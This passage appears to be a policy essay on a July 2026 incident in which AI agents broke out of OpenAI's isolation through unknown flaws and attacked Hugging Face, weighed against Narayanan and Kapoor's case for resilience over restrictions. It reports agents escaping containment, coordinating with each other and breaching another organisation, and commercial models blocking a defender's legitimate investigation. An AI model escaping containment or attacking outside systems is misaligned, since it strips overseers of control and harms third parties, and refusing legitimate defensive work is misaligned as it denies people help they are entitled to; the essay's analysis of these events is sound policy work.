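The companies' estimates deserve some caution, however. OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so a good result on the same records is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different attack. OpenAI had also tested the isolation that failed, and the agents got through by using flaws nobody knew about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

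Both views fit the events of July, but they differ on what happens when the agents are much better. The calm view holds only if AI acting alone does not far surpass people using AI tools. It therefore depends on a limit to takeoff, though Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how slowly firms adopt AI may not depend on one.

### The case for resilience

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, two months before the break-in, sets out what Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should do. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it is taken before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Limits on which models a company may release can meet all three conditions. They prefer building *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand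 harm and recover from it.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting access mainly because it would gain little time. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. They compare AI to computer worms, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Society responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. They concede that the transition was painful, since attackers had the advantage for a time and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

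The July incidents support part of this argument. Restrictions on releasing models would not have protected Hugging Face, since the main model was never for sale. But the incidents weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's view that regulators are right to focus on how AI is used instead of how it is developed. A regulator that supervised only AI products would have had nothing to inspect before the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for transparency requirements, and the incidents suggest this exception should cover internal tests and training runs as well as finished models.

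Resilience also needs money and cooperation from many organisations. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences and to release the details of the attack so that others could study them. A laboratory that paid for such defences would speed their spread to organisations that had not caused the danger.

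### Slow institutions as defenders

The friction that delays AI in the economy also delays these defences. Kapoor and Narayanan call for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, all among the slowest institutions to adopt new technology. They blame the weak public response so far on the veto points and procedures that the American government has accumulated over decades. By May, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures their opponents also support, such as auditing AI companies and protecting safety researchers.

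Safety rules can hinder defenders too. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument that a model often lacks the context to judge whether a request is harmful. It also shows that a skilled defender can work as fast as an attacker. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own computing power, and few schools could have done the same.

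Investigators also need time. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need far more, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. The public reports appeared 106 days after the first message between agents. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 89 days, as METR estimated in January, it more than doubled in that time.

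A faster takeoff can leave defenders further behind even if they adopt defences at the same speed. Suppose a hospital takes three years to adopt a defence against each new generation of AI. If a generation arrives every year, the hospital is three generations behind. If one arrives every four months, it is nine behind. To stay only three behind, it would have to adopt each defence in one year. By the lag formula, AI would have to do about three quarters of the adoption work to make this possible, assuming it does that work ten times as fast as people.

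If AI could do almost none of that work, as causal independence implies, a faster takeoff would leave defenders further behind in direct proportion to its speed. In a related argument, *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for the opposite reason to the one they give, because AI is so unusual that slowing down defences while adversaries advance would be dangerous.

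Being several generations behind matters less if old defences keep working. Strong passwords would have stopped some of Anthropic's models, and they will stop some of the next generation. Separating critical systems from the internet, keeping backups and screening orders for dangerous biological materials should also keep working for years, and they don't require predicting what the next model will do. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used flaws its engineers hadn't known about, and a hospital cannot repair such flaws in advance. It has to notice the intruder and respond quickly, which takes trained staff or automated systems that many hospitals have yet to adopt.
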